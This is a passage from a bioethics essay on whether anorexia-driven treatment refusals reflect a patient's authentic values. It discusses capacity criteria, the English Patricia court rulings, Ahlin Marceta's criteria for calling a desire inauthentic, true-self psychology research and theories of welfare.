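Kim has since helped develop a criterion that avoids sorting values into healthy and pathological ones by considering whether a patient can value things and decide accordingly, whatever those things are. *The ability to value* (Harcarik, Kim and Millum, 2024) divides this ability into four components and illustrates how each can fail.

A patient must first have some relevant values. Someone with severe depression may not care whether he lives or dies, so his "refusal" is only a drift towards doing nothing. The patient must also have access to those values. A terror of needles can block that access, even in someone who earlier said she wanted the injection. Third, the patient must be able to reason with the values. A man with schizophrenia who agrees to a pacemaker whenever a reassuring senior cardiologist visits, but refuses whenever a junior one comes to fetch him,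 has not reached a decision that anyone can carry out. Finally, the patient must be able to act on the conclusion. An addict who has decided to stay clean may fail to do so.

Harcarik and colleagues hold that an impairment in one of these components can justify taking away someone's right to decide only if it is substantial and explained by some dysfunction of the mind or brain. The second requirement is meant to stop clinicians from finding impairments in everyone whose values they dislike.

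Many patients with anorexia could fail on this account. One of Hope's interviewees said that part of her asked for help while another part screamed at her to run away, which Harcarik and colleagues take as a sign of impaired reasoning. Another described lying in hospital while her mother offered her melon and told her it was just water. She badly wanted to eat it and decided to, but her hands shook and she couldn't. Harcarik and colleagues reject any single verdict on all patients with anorexia, and they say that even a patient who lacks capacity should not automatically be treated by force.

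Unusual values alone don't show that someone's ability to value is impaired. Harcarik and colleagues discuss a man who wants surgeons to amputate a healthy leg because it has always felt alien to him. His feeling is pathological, but he can weigh a life with constant distress against a life without the leg, so his ability to value seems intact.

By the same reasoning, E's does too. She compares the risk of dying within a year with a life without anorexia, prefers the risk, and acts on that preference. The only component in doubt is access. If she still cares about her friends but starvation has numbed the feeling, treatment might restore her access to a value she still holds, but it can't do so if she has stopped caring about them. Harcarik and colleagues admit that in practice it may be very hard to tell a patient who lacks a value from one who cannot access it.

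A further practical objection is the lack of evidence. Appelbaum thinks that anyone who proposes a new criterion should show that it detects real impairment, does not flag unimpaired people, and leads different assessors to the same answer. Harcarik and colleagues accept that they do not yet have such data.

### K, J and E

K's delusion about her digestion already means that she lacks capacity by the standard test, so her doctors don't have to ask whether her values are her own.

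J, Tarasenko-Struc's third patient, is a 23-year-old man who developed anorexia after he took up competitive swimming. Most of the time he experiences it as an alien force that threatens everything he cares about, including his life. Sometimes he copes by telling himself that a slim figure is his heart's desire, but he can't keep this up for long. He knows he needs treatment and fears he isn't strong enough to go through with it. Feeding him against his protests would serve values he already has and would admit to having on most days. This would be soft, or weak, paternalism, because his refusal defeats his own ends.

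How many patients are like J depends on how compulsive anorexia is. More than a third of the patients Lauren Godier and Rebecca Park interviewed described compulsion as central to their illness, and more than two thirds felt they had lost some control over restricting their food. Tarasenko-Struc answers that the urge to restrict food cannot be irresistible, because a fair number of patients seek treatment voluntarily. But a patient may be able to ask for help and still be unable to eat, as may have been true of the woman who wanted the melon.

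Hope and his colleagues offer another explanation of refusal. As Tarasenko-Struc describes it, patients know that they are dangerously thin, but an intense fear makes them experience themselves as fat and leads them to refuse food. When a doctor asks why, they look for a reason that would make sense of the refusal, and say they would rather die than gain weight. If this is right, a doctor who respects that preference is respecting a rationalisation the patient made up to answer the question.

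The account may well fit the people Hope's team interviewed, but Tarasenko-Struc objects that a fear can also support a real preference. Suppose someone is so frightened of needles that she would risk serious harm to avoid one. If she wishes she weren't frightened, her refusal may not be fully voluntary. But if she thinks needles really are that horrible, and is willing to let the fear guide her, then she does prefer to avoid them, even at the risk of serious harm.

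Louis Charland and colleagues argue that anorexia is a passion, a lasting emotional state that directs a person's intelligence and will toward serving a fixed idea. This describes E well, but it also describes people in love and many athletes. Tarasenko-Struc imagines a man so devoted to football that he would rather die than lose a foot. Even if his doctors think this is absurd, they may not amputate without his consent.

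E has no delusion about her illness, does not experience it as a force acting against her will, and is not torn. The only remaining reason to give her refusal less weight than the footballer's would be that the value behind it is not her own. Only E's case needs the authenticity argument, and nobody knows how many patients embrace anorexia as fully as she does. Tarasenko-Struc thinks patients who seem like E may turn out to be more like J, deeply ambivalent and deceiving themselves. He also warns that it is easy to force treatment on people by insisting that they want it deep down. A doctor who suspects ambivalence should be able to point to something the patient has said or done that shows it.

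### An illness has no aims

Anorexia resembles manipulation in some respects. It can change what a person cares about without engaging her judgement, and she then uses the new value to judge anyone who offers to help. Argument may fail to persuade her, as it would fail to persuade Beth on the morning after the brainwashing.

Starvation also affects a patient continuously. It impairs her concentration and can make her thinking less clear, and food may reverse some of this. Feeding her could therefore be a little like getting a hostage away from her captor, because it gives her a chance to reconsider in better conditions.

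But an illness does not want anything, so it cannot respond to a patient's doubts as a captor would. When a patient hides food or argues brilliantly against a meal plan, she is using her own ingenuity. Talk of a power struggle may accurately describe how this feels to her, but she is not carrying out anyone else's wishes. Nobody has lied to her or stands to gain. If manipulated values are suspect because somebody else governs the person through them, anorexic values are not suspect for that reason. The objection to them has to be Pugh's, that an illness can disrupt how a person's desires relate to the rest of her.

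The remedy also differs, because judges could order the son in *DL* to leave his father alone without doing anything to the father, but doctors can treat anorexia only by treating the patient. Whether treatment resembles the orders in *DL* or a deprogramming depends on what the doctors would count as success. If they feed a patient until she can think clearly and then accept what she decides, the treatment can succeed even if she still values thinness above everything. If they would continue until she gave up that value, they are doing what deprogrammers do, though with a much better reason, since she may die.

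### What patients think of compulsion later

All 29 participants Tan and colleagues interviewed thought it was right to treat someone with anorexia against her will if this was necessary to save her life. Many who had resisted treatment were grateful for it afterwards. One said she hated to think that people might have left her alone just because she had said no.

The participants were less sure about using compulsion to cure the disorder itself. Two thought it could help early on, but most believed that recovery requires the patient's cooperation and that compulsion at the wrong time could do harm. One said she had begun to vomit after meals because her clinic made her gain weight faster than she could bear.

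The patients cared most about how their parents and clinicians had treated them. Some who had been given no choice did not resent it, because they trusted the people who made the decision. Those who did feel coerced mostly complained that staff had belittled them or had not listened.

This supports force less than it seems to. Only two of the 29 had ever been legally ordered into treatment, though 15 had lost some freedom of choice, often because a doctor threatened them with an order. Nobody can interview patients who died, and those who left treatment in anger are hard to find. Later gratitude may also be a product of the treatment, as it was for the woman whose family argued her out of her faith.

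There is little evidence on whether compulsory treatment works. Tan and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the limited research did not clearly link formal compulsory treatment to worse results, in the short or the long term. This is somewhat reassuring about harm but does not show a benefit. Elzakkers followed up 56 of the 70 women after one year and 50 after two. *Alexithymia and Treatment Outcome in Anorexia Nervosa* summarises the results as showing that women who had started with full capacity now had mild anorexia, while those with diminished capacity were still moderately ill and more likely to need inpatient treatment. Both groups had gained weight. Capacity therefore seems to help predict how a patient will fare, but these figures do not show whether forcing treatment on her would improve her prognosis.

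### Patricia

English judges have repeatedly had to decide these questions for one woman, whom they call Patricia to protect her identity. She has had anorexia since she was about ten. She is also autistic and has a diagnosis of pathological demand avoidance, which she says makes her fight anything people try to impose on her. Mrs Justice Arbuthnot sets out her history in *Patricia's Father & Ors v Patricia* (2025). By 2023 Patricia had stayed in specialist eating disorder units 27 times and had spent only eight months at home in 13 years. Clinicians had force-fed her under restraint six times, which she called torture.

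In May 2023 Mr Justice Moor had to decide whether Patricia should be force-fed again, through a tube passed from her nose into her stomach while staff held her down. His court, the Court of Protection, makes decisions for adults in England and Wales who lack capacity. He found reason to believe that Patricia could not decide about her own treatment, so he had to decide what would be in her best interests. Three doctors recommended forced feeding. But Patricia had promised to eat more, and within days she had gone from 700 calories a day to 1,200. Moor ruled out force because he thought it would cause her enormous distress and achieve at most a short-term improvement.

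By October she was worse again. Moor nevertheless extended his order to cover every hospital admission and added that doctors should not give her any treatment she did not want, though he recognised that she might well die. This gave her, a patient without capacity, almost the same power to refuse treatment as a Jehovah's Witness with capacity.

In March 2025 Patricia was 25 and weighed about 19 kilograms, as much as a five-year-old. She had not walked unaided for two years. Specialist units would not admit her, partly because she was so ill and partly because of Moor's order. That January, one unit had closed three of its beds so its staff could support her in an ordinary hospital, on a plan she had helped to write. The support ended after eight days because she could not keep to the plan. Her parents and aunt, who believed the hospital was about to discharge her to die, asked the court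 to lift the order.

A psychiatrist, Dr Ibrahim, told Arbuthnot that values driven by anorexia do not come from the patient's authentic self. Arbuthnot was not convinced that anyone could make this distinction for Patricia, whose values and beliefs had always been bound up with the illness. If an identity test looked back to Patricia's life before anorexia, it could draw only on who she was as a child of nine or ten.

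The judge, Arbuthnot, gave more weight to the conflict between Patricia's own wishes. Patricia had texted her aunt that she didn't want to die and that she wanted to walk up mountains and swim in the sea, yet she would not eat enough even to walk across a room. Moor's order had left Patricia to decide whether to accept treatment, but her anorexia prevented her from accepting it. Arbuthnot concluded that the autonomy Moor had given Patricia had "laid an impossible burden on her", and lifted the order on 31 July 2025.

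This reasoning treats Patricia as a patient like J, whose refusal defeats his own ends, but a real patient can fit more than one of Tarasenko-Struc's vignettes. Patricia also resembled K. She reasoned that she had been at her current weight for a long time and had not yet died, and she told the judge that she had come a long way since 2023, although she was now closer to death than she had been then. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* describes the same pattern in young patients, who may be clear that they do not want to die but not see death as imminent. Patricia also had something in common with E. She told her doctors that she did not want a complete cure, only a weight at which she could live with anorexia, and her therapist had described the illness as woven into her sense of self.

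Arbuthnot also agreed with the family's barrister that the court had allowed Patricia's anorexia "to call the shots". That phrase makes the decision sound easier than it was, because Patricia herself feels the feeding tube, and she herself bargained over every item on the menu and emailed the judge's clerk to defend the order.

The experts disagreed about whether force would help. Paul Robinson, a psychiatrist who had specialised in eating disorders for 40 years, had told Moor that it offered less than a 5 per cent chance of significant and lasting improvement, but that he would not let one of his patients die of anorexia. Ibrahim cited research in which 70 per cent of patients did well. A psychologist who knew Patricia had found her more flexible and in a better mood after she gained even a little weight. Her consultant, who also knew her well, thought forced feeding was against her interests.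 Arbuthnot found the benefits and harms nearly equal and decided in favour of trying to save her life. She did not order anyone to feed Patricia, and left the choice of treatment to clinicians.

In September 2025 a hospital run by Cygnet Healthcare admitted Patricia and detained her under the Mental Health Act. At first she mostly took nutritional drinks, and staff fed her by tube when she did not drink enough. Over the following months they used the tube more and more. From 1 July 2026 they stopped letting her eat or drink her nutrition and fed her entirely by tube, twice a day, with restraint and sedation. The hospital said this was because she had not been gaining enough weight. Patricia said she was still willing to eat, and that the hospital was offering her a false choice between forced feeding and no feeding.

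Patricia asked the Court of Protection to declare that she had capacity to decide about food, and that further forced feeding was against her best interests. Mr Justice Peel (2026) dismissed the application in *Patricia v Cygnet Healthcare Ltd* on 23 July, without deciding whether the feeding was in her best interests. He found reason to believe that she lacked capacity, which would normally have allowed the court to decide for her. But he held that the court has no power over treatment that a hospital is giving for a mental disorder under the Mental Health Act's compulsory treatment rules. Patricia's barrister argued that the law only stops the court from authorising such treatment, and that the court could still declare it to be against her interests. Peel rejected this distinction because he considered decisions to give treatment and decisions to withhold it inseparable. Patricia could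 still seek judicial review in another court or bring a human rights claim.

### When capacity makes no difference

Under the Mental Health Act, the clinician in charge can treat a detained patient's mental disorder without her consent, and Peel stresses that this holds whether or not she has capacity. English courts accept that tube feeding is treatment for anorexia. To detain someone for treatment, a hospital must show that her disorder makes treatment in hospital appropriate, that she needs it for her health or safety or to protect others, that she cannot get it without detention, and that suitable treatment is available. It does not have to show that her values are inauthentic.

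If E lived in England, her doctors could therefore detain and feed her even if they accepted that she had capacity and that her love of thinness was entirely her own. They could not use the same power to give a Jehovah's Witness a blood transfusion, because his faith is not a mental disorder and the transfusion would not treat one.

The law gives a clear answer to the moral puzzle of anorexia, but only by giving a psychiatric disorder more weight than it has in the ethics of capacity. The Act is also inconsistent. Doctors normally may not give electroconvulsive therapy to a detained patient who is capable of understanding it and refuses, although severe depression can also kill. Anyone who thinks the Act is right about E has to explain why a capable patient may refuse electroconvulsive therapy but not tube feeding.

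## Can an observer tell whether a value is authentic?

Mrs Justice Arbuthnot was not convinced that anyone could separate Patricia's own values from those of her anorexia. If doctors cannot tell the two apart in other patients, they cannot act on the difference between authentic and inauthentic values, even if it is real.

In *The impossibility of reliably determining the authenticity of desires* (2017), Jesper Ahlin Marceta, then writing as Jesper Ahlin, argued that doctors cannot reliably tell whether a patient's desires are authentic, whatever the patient's condition. He discusses desires instead of values because he regards desires as the basic ingredients of decisions, but the same difficulty applies to values. He has since taken back part of the argument.

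### Anna refuses an operation

Ahlin's example is Anna, a young professional ballet dancer. She has moved across the country to attend the best schools and given up relationships that got in the way of her career. Her friends say she loves dancing more than anything else. She then injures her leg badly, and without a minor operation she risks an amputation. She understands this and reasons well about it, but she refuses the operation. She has no illness that could explain her choice, and nobody is pressuring her.

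Anna's doctor thinks she is not being herself. Because Anna has capacity, her refusal stands. If a valid refusal also had to be authentic, the doctor might be able to set hers aside, but would need some way to check whether it was authentic. Ahlin takes the demand for such a check from Sjöstrand and Juth and applies it to three families of theories of authenticity.

Sanctionist theories are endorsement tests that count a desire as Anna's own if she would approve of it knowing why she has it. Nobody can observe what Anna would think in a state of mind she has never been in. Her doctor could try to bring her into that state by explaining why she has the desire, but would then have to know that she had reached it and that her approval was genuine. Ahlin thinks this would take brain imaging that does not exist. That seems too demanding, since we usually find out whether people approve of something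 by asking them. Giving Anna the explanation is harder, because neither she nor her doctor knows why she is refusing.

In originist theories, a desire's authenticity depends on its origin, so the doctor would have to find out when Anna's desire began and whether she controlled the process that led to it. This might take deep psychological analysis, a detailed biography and interviews with people who were close to her at the time. A hospital could hardly do this for every puzzling refusal, and Anna would have to consent to the investigation.

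Coherentist theories, which are identity tests, count a desire as a person's own if it fits with her other desires. Anna's refusal plainly doesn't fit. Ahlin objects that the doctor would need a complete list of Anna's desires, including those she would have in situations that haven't come up yet. This requirement is also too demanding, since a sister who has known Anna for twenty years can tell without one that the refusal is out of character.

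Ahlin's other objection to coherentist theories is much better, because it would hold even if the list were complete. When two desires conflict, the conflict does not show which to discard. Anna's refusal may be the alien element, or she may have danced all these years to please her mother, and the refusal may be the first thing she has wanted for herself. Ahlin compares her to a woman who surprises everyone close to her by telling them that she is homosexual. Her desire conflicts with everything they have seen of her, but they would be wrong to conclude from this that it is not her own. To favour the larger set of desires, an observer needs a further judgement about which desires should take priority, and observation cannot supply it.

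Ahlin's scheme does not include stability tests. A doctor could easily ask the family how long Anna has felt this way, but could not tell from the answer whether the feeling was a sudden symptom or a sincere change of heart.

Ahlin concluded that authenticity should not be a condition of informed consent. A surprising refusal would still give the doctor reason to check that Anna has understood, to explain the operation in another way, or to ask a colleague to confirm what she has heard. Two years later, in *Authenticity in Bioethics*, Ahlin Marceta (2019) called the claim that authenticity is impossible to detect "an overstatement". He now thinks it is only difficult to detect and may have some role in consent after all.

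### Building a criterion

The practical alternative is to look for evidence that a desire is inauthentic. Ahlin (2018), in *What Justifies Judgments of Inauthenticity?*, asks when there is enough reason to believe that a person would disapprove of her own desire if she thought about it critically and knew the facts. Until someone produces such a reason, her desires count as authentic. Signs that a person would disown a desire should be easier to find than proof that she would endorse it. Finding no such signs doesn't show that the desire is authentic, only that nobody is justified in calling it inauthentic.

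Ahlin starts with a case in which a desire seems as clearly inauthentic as any could be. A man of forty developed a sexual interest in children and made subtle advances to his young stepdaughter. He joined a twelve-step programme for sexual addiction so that he could return to his family. Doctors then found a brain tumour. The interest disappeared when surgeons removed the tumour, and when the interest came back, the tumour had too. Ahlin says that if an observer may not call this desire inauthentic, perhaps no one may call any desire inauthentic.

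The tumour case suggests a first condition, that the desire has an alien cause, which Ahlin defines as one that is not a normal part of this particular person's physical and mental makeup. Suppose the man had been born with the tumour. He might have come to think of himself as someone who cannot live near a school, and moved somewhere remote. The tumour would then be normal for him, and there would be less reason to think he would regard the desire as foreign.

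An alien cause does not by itself show that a desire is inauthentic. Ahlin imagines a sugar addict whose parents rewarded her with sweets and who lives next to a chocolate factory. She develops a tumour that makes her crave sugar. The tumour is alien to her, but she already craved sugar for several other reasons, and nothing suggests that she would now disown the craving.

The desire must therefore also depart from her practical identity, the roles and commitments through which she understands herself. Small conflicts don't count, since someone can want a beer at lunch and a clear head in the afternoon without either desire being alien to her. The man's interest in children counted because it threatened the family life he cared about most. Departure alone is not enough either, since a man with no tumour might discover late in life that he had always had such an interest.

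The combination works for the man with the tumour but gives the wrong answer when a change is welcome. Suppose a man has been attracted to children all his life, and a tumour takes the attraction away. The cause is alien and the change is a radical departure, but he might well regard the tumour as a blessing. Sacks's patient with syphilis is a real example. At about eighty-eight, she noticed that she felt younger and livelier, and her friends thought her flirting improper at her age. She suspected syphilis because she had been treated for it in her youth. When tests proved her right, she asked Sacks to stop the infection getting worse but not to cure it, and he found a treatment that did this.

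Ahlin's first solution was to apply the criterion only to people who want to live by prevailing social and moral standards, and only to desires that those standards seriously condemn. In the later version, Ahlin Marceta replaced these restrictions with the condition about harm, which limits the criterion to people whose medical condition may lead them to hurt themselves or others. The criterion still requires both an alien cause and a departure from identity.

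Alienness and departure come in degrees, so judgements of authenticity do too. Ahlin Marceta (2020) points out in *Resolved and unresolved bioethical authenticity problems* that nobody knows what caused Anna's refusal, so nobody may call it inauthentic, however surprising it is. If a scan later showed a tumour, Anna's doctor might be entitled to think differently, even though her desire would be the same.

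### Amy

Ahlin Marceta tried the criterion on Amy, an imaginary patient who had refused treatment while ill with anorexia. Her words come from real interviews with several patients. He treats the illness as plainly alien to her, but her statements about her identity conflict. She says that anorexia had made her meaner, but also that it is a huge part of her life and that she would feel lost without it. He concludes that observers may judge her refusal inauthentic only to a limited extent.

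Even this modest result depends on Ahlin Marceta's doubtful assumption that anorexia is alien to Amy because it is a disorder. His own example of a man born with a tumour suggests that a disorder can be normal for the person who has it. If a tumour can become part of how a man is made, it is hard to see why anorexia could not become part of Patricia, who has had it since childhood.

The test on Amy also shows that using the criterion is better than relying on an impression that the patient is not herself. The clinician has to ask when the desire appeared, what caused it and what else the patient cares about, and has to write down the evidence on both sides. But the evidence was nearly balanced in Amy's case, which is the kind Ahlin Marceta designed the criterion for.

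### Whose idea of harm?

Assessors may use their own values to decide what counts as harm. Sacks's patient was harmless as long as she only flirted. Suppose she had also begun giving her savings to the young men. Her children would probably say she was hurting herself, while she might say she was finally enjoying her money. In the thesis, Ahlin Marceta accepts that what "hurt" means depends on prevailing social and moral standards, and that the new condition may not differ in practice from the one it replaced.

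His defence is that judgements of competence have never been free of values, because someone always has to choose how much ability is enough. This is true, but the worry remains, because an assessor who decides that what a patient wants is harmful is setting a standard for her goals, which value neutrality was meant to prevent. Deciding how well she must understand an operation sets a standard only for her thinking.

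It is also unclear why harm should bear on authenticity. Suppose the same kind of tumour makes one shy man generous to strangers and another cruel to them. Under the criterion, an observer may call the cruelty inauthentic but not the generosity, although both arose in the same way and both are out of character. Ahlin Marceta can answer that the criterion concerns when observers may make the judgement, and that they should not make it when nothing is at stake. This is reasonable, but it turns the harm condition into a rule about when to investigate, which doesn't help an investigator determine whether the desire is the person's own.

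A simpler reason to regard the old woman's new desires as her own was that she knew their cause, thought about it and approved of them. Under the endorsement theory behind the criterion, that is enough, and her approval would have counted in the same way if the desires had been dangerous. E also knows her diagnosis and approves of her devotion to thinness. If an assessor overrules E's approval because her desire is harmful, but accepts the old woman's because hers is not, the assessor is judging authenticity by their own view of harm instead of by the patient's reflection.

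### Causes outside medicine

Ahlin Marceta acknowledges in his 2020 paper that the criterion "side-steps" the moral problem instead of solving it, because it leaves out manipulation. He gives two examples from other philosophers. One is a boy whose mother beat him if he did not practise the piano, and who grew up to love playing but still condemns what she did. The other is Edgar, a crime boss's son, whose father used ordinary praise and discouragement to raise him to be selfish and violent. Neither has a medical condition, so under the criterion nobody may call their desires inauthentic, whatever their parents did.

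One could drop the medical restriction and keep the rest. The hostage's loyalty to her captor would then probably count as inauthentic, because a kidnapping is clearly an alien cause and her loyalty departs from everything she cared about before. Helen's devotion to her community might also count as inauthentic. Edgar's cruelty still would not, because his upbringing is part of what formed him and he has no earlier identity for the cruelty to depart from.

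The wider criterion would also put the man who became a Jehovah's Witness last week at risk. His refusal of blood departs from his previous life, and doctors will think it harms him. The judgment then depends on whether his conversion had an alien cause. In medicine, assessors can use a list of disorders as a rough guide to which causes to suspect. They have no such list for sermons, friendships and seminars, so they would need a way to tell education from indoctrination, which origin tests have failed to provide.

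### Seeing the good in people

Psychological research suggests that when observers judge what belongs to someone's "true self", they mostly choose what they themselves admire. In 2014 George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe asked people to imagine someone who had changed, for example from a neglectful father into a loving one, or the reverse. Participants said whether the new behaviour came from his true self, from a surface self he had learned from society, or from neither. They tended to choose the true self when he became better and the surface self when he became worse.

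The original study had 130 participants. Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated it with 803 American adults in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, and the result held up. When participants had to choose between the two selves, the direction of the change explained roughly 20% of the variation in their answers (partial eta squared = 0.20). That effect is about half the size of the original but still large.

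Another of the 2014 experiments is more relevant to doctors and judges because it dealt with changes that liberals and conservatives evaluate differently. Participants were more likely to place a change in the true self if it agreed with their own politics. This effect was small in the original experiment (0.04), but Lee and Feldman found a much larger one (0.35). In *The True Self*, Strohminger, Knobe and Newman give the example of homosexual desire, which liberals tend to think belongs to a man's true self and conservatives tend to think does not.

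Strohminger and colleagues report that people from Russia, Singapore and Colombia, and even misanthropes, also see the true self as good. People think this way about both themselves and others, which is unusual because they judge themselves more favourably than others in most respects. The researchers suggest that this belief in a good true self may explain why clinical psychologists often describe mental illness as covering up the real person.

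When a daughter recovers from anorexia, her parents will probably feel that they have their real daughter back, whether or not that is true. When a student joins a religious group, his parents think he has lost himself and the group thinks he has found himself, and both views fit the experiments equally well. The same tendency could affect what patients say about themselves. A woman who says after treatment that anorexia was never really her may mainly be saying that she now thinks it was bad.

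These experiments do not show that the parents are wrong, or that people have no true selves. Most participants were members of the public judging strangers from a few lines of text, and a psychiatrist who has known a patient for years has much more to go on. But more information may not remove the tendency. A strong feeling that "this isn't really her" is weak evidence if people have it whenever someone they care about starts to value something they think is bad.

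### Doctors judging the same patient

Clinicians disagree even when they have identical information. Takimoto gave 223 physicians in Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States the same written case of a patient with anorexia who refuses treatment. Thirty-one thought the patient had full capacity, 123 thought it was diminished, and 69 thought the patient had none. Answers to this question did not differ significantly between the three countries.

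They did differ on what to do next. Takimoto asked the physicians who thought the patient had at least some capacity whether they would respect the refusal. In the United States 37 of 55 said yes, as did 30 of 58 in the United Kingdom, but only 7 of 41 in Japan. They had all read about the same patient, so the disagreement must come from the physicians and the systems they work in.

Takimoto also asked what physicians consider important when they assess capacity. Of the British and American respondents who found no capacity, 77 per cent chose "psychopathological values", meaning values that come from the anorexia, compared with 57 per cent of those who found some capacity. Takimoto suggests adding such values to the standard assessment. But the survey cannot show whether these physicians found incapacity because they looked for pathological values, or decided that the patient had to be treated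 and then looked for a reason. It also provides no independent way to tell which physicians were right about the patient.

Different methods also give conflicting results for real patients. Takimoto reports that in Elzakkers's study, 48 per cent of the women whom clinicians judged to have diminished capacity had full capacity on the MacCAT-T.

Judgments of capacity can also depend on the kind of patient. Sjöstrand, Karlsson and colleagues (2015), in *Conceptions of decision-making capacity in psychiatry*, interviewed eight psychiatrists in the Stockholm area. The psychiatrists described capacity much as the textbooks do, though none seemed to know the literature. But when they discussed cases, they tended to treat a psychiatric patient's refusal of care as a sign of incapacity. One said this of seriously ill people with paranoid schizophrenia. Another, asked about patients in general medicine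 who ignore medical advice, said that they understand the consequences and do it anyway.

Asked directly, the psychiatrists usually agreed that someone with a serious psychiatric disorder can have capacity. Sjöstrand and colleagues think Swedish law may explain the inconsistency, since it lets doctors treat people with serious psychiatric disorders against their will, but hardly anyone else. One psychiatrist said a capable person is someone who either isn't mentally ill or doesn't urgently need care, which turns the legal grounds for compulsion into a definition of incapacity. Psychiatric disorders often impair decisions, so some extra suspicion may be justified. However, earlier research suggests incapacity may be about as common among patients in general hospitals as in psychiatric ones. Eight interviews are too few to show how widespread the double standard is, but they do show that a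 doctor can easily adopt it without noticing.

Authenticity is hard to judge partly because the same refusal often supports several diagnoses. *Emotion and Value in the Evaluation of Medical Decision-Making Capacity* (Hermann, Trachsel and colleagues, 2016) discusses a man who wants treatment but refuses it because he is terrified of needles. An assessor could say that the fear conflicts with what he really wants, that it has overwhelmed his ability to think, or that it is not an acceptable reason. Another man in the paper refuses to spend two weeks in hospital because he would have to leave his plants, which he calls his dearest companions. The assessor's own attitude to plants may influence whether he is judged eccentric or incompetent.

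Hermann and colleagues doubt that fixed criteria could cover such cases and prefer judgements that take account of the whole person. That leaves more room for the assessor's own values. They hope to limit this risk by having assessors state which values they are relying on, so that others can challenge those values. This would help with the man and his plants, because a colleague could ask what is wrong with the man's reason. It would help less with a value that nearly all doctors reject, such as E's.

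### How often would a good assessor be wrong?

An assessor who is usually right could still make many mistakes. Suppose that 100 patients with capacity refuse treatment, and 20 of the refusals rest on inauthentic values. The assessor catches 80 per cent of these but also wrongly flags 20 per cent of the others. She therefore flags 16 of the 20 inauthentic refusals and 16 of the 80 authentic ones, so half of her flags are wrong. She also misses four inauthentic refusals.

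These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on how common inauthentic values are among the patients she sees.

| Inauthentic refusals per 100 | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 19 | 17% |
| 20 | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% |

This gives Ahlin Marceta a better argument for the medical restriction than any he offers. If inauthentic values are rare in general but common among people with certain illnesses, an assessor who examines only those people will make fewer mistaken judgments of inauthenticity for each correct one. But someone would first have to find out which illnesses these are.

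A second opinion could also help if the two assessors' mistakes are independent. In that case, requiring both to agree would flag about 13 of the 20 inauthentic refusals and only about 3 of the 80 authentic ones, so four out of five flags would be right. But the experiments on the true self suggest that people with the same values will make the same mistakes. If two doctors both find it unthinkable that anyone could really prefer thinness to life, the second will agree with the first about E whether or not the first is right.

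Nobody knows how often assessors misjudge authenticity, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure this. There is no better test of authenticity to check an assessor against, as there can be for a new blood test. Researchers could measure how often assessors agree, but two assessors can agree because they share a prejudice.

How much the errors matter depends on what happens to the people an assessor flags. If the doctor only talks to them again, as Ahlin suggests for Anna, the 16 people flagged by mistake have to explain themselves twice. If the doctor forces treatment on everyone flagged, those 16 lose the right to refuse because an assessor misjudged what they cared about.

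## If a value is not the person's own, may others override it?

Suppose Helen's devotion to her community is not her own, and her sister can prove it. To justify overriding it, her sister would still need to show that Helen would be better off outside the community, and that other people may decide this for her.

### Which of her values decide what is good for her?

According to one common theory of welfare (how well a life goes for the person living it), people are better off the more they get what they value. Helen is doing very well by her present values, but by the values she held as a nurse at twenty-four, she has lost ten years, her sister and her trip to South America. If she left and took up her old interests again, she would probably come to see these as losses.

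If we judge what is good for a person only by their present values, manipulation stops being harmful as soon as it succeeds. If we always give priority to earlier values, the cardiologist who left for a rural clinic made herself worse off. And if we go by the values Helen would have after a rescue, her rescuers can justify the rescue by changing her values thoroughly enough.

*Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (Groll 2012) describes a debate over a similar choice in dementia. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gives "critical" interests, which only a competent person can have, priority over "experiential" interests such as comfort and enjoyment, so he thinks a patient's earlier instructions should usually prevail. Rebecca Dresser would sometimes set those instructions aside if the patient's present life still has enough pleasure. Dworkin's distinction is less useful for Helen, because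 she is still competent and her devotion is a considered view of how to live.

Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, sets out a theory by L. W. Sumner that seems to fit her case well. Sumner thinks that welfare is authentic happiness. A person is doing well if she is satisfied with her life and that satisfaction is informed and autonomous. It is informed if no further facts would change her assessment, and autonomous if it does not come from something like coercion, indoctrination or exploitation.

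The information requirement applies to a businessman who dies believing that his family loves him and his firm is thriving. In fact his wife was unfaithful, his children were nice to him only so they could borrow the car, and his partner was embezzling. The autonomy requirement applies to people like the beggar or the dominated housewife who say they are content. They may have no false beliefs about their circumstances, but Sumner suspects they never had a chance to form standards of their own.

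Helen's happiness fails the autonomy requirement, so on Sumner's theory it does not count as welfare. But she would not necessarily be better off elsewhere. If her sister takes her away and she spends the next ten years lonely and miserable, with a clear view of her situation, her misery will be authentic. She will have gone from no welfare to a life that is bad for her. So her sister needs evidence that Helen would be happy outside, as well as evidence that her present happiness is inauthentic.

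Petersen objects that Sumner's requirements of information and autonomy exclude suffering as well as happiness. Suppose a man points a toy gun that you think is real at you, counts to ten, and walks away. You would not have been afraid if you had known it was a toy, so on Petersen's reading of Sumner we can't say you were badly off while he was counting. The same reasoning would let a doctor ignore a patient's terror of gaining weight, because the terror comes from a value that isn't her own. It seems better to say that inauthentic happiness and suffering both count to some extent. But Petersen points out that Sumner could then no longer treat information and autonomy as necessary for welfare.

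Sumner also does not say which judgement has authority when a person's judgement changes over time. When the businessman learns the truth, Sumner lets him decide whether those years were a farce or were good anyway. But he might call them a farce at sixty and good at seventy, with the same facts in front of him. Helen could change her mind about her ten years in the same way. Bognar (2010) argues in *Authentic Happiness* that Sumner's conditions lead him to an extreme subjectivism about welfare.

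Objective theories avoid this by holding that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whatever they want. *The Elements of Well-Being* points out that a man can be satisfied with his friendships, knowledge and creative work while being wrong about all of them. Sumner objects that a theory of welfare must not rank some kinds of life above others. Kraut (2013), in *Human Diversity and the Nature of Well-Being*, rejects that rule and defends a list of goods, though he agrees that many kinds of life are good.

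A list like this easily explains why E's life is going badly, since she has lost her friends and will soon lose everything else. But the explanation doesn't depend on authenticity. If thinness is worth little, that is true whether E came to love it through her illness or through her own thinking. A longer life would also be good for the Jehovah's Witness, so an objective theory cannot by itself explain why doctors may override one refusal and not the other.

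On hybrid theories, something benefits a person only if it is worth having and she also enjoys it or cares about it. Friends, for example, do little for a person who feels nothing for them. If these theories are right, a rescue would benefit Helen only if she came to enjoy or care about what it gave her, and nobody can be sure beforehand that she would.

### Can a badly formed preference be a good guide?

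An adaptive preference is one a person forms by adjusting to bad or restricted options. Martha Nussbaum thinks such preferences are a poor measure of how well people are doing. She describes poor women in India who had come to accept violence or malnutrition as normal, and would judge their situation by what they are able to do and be.

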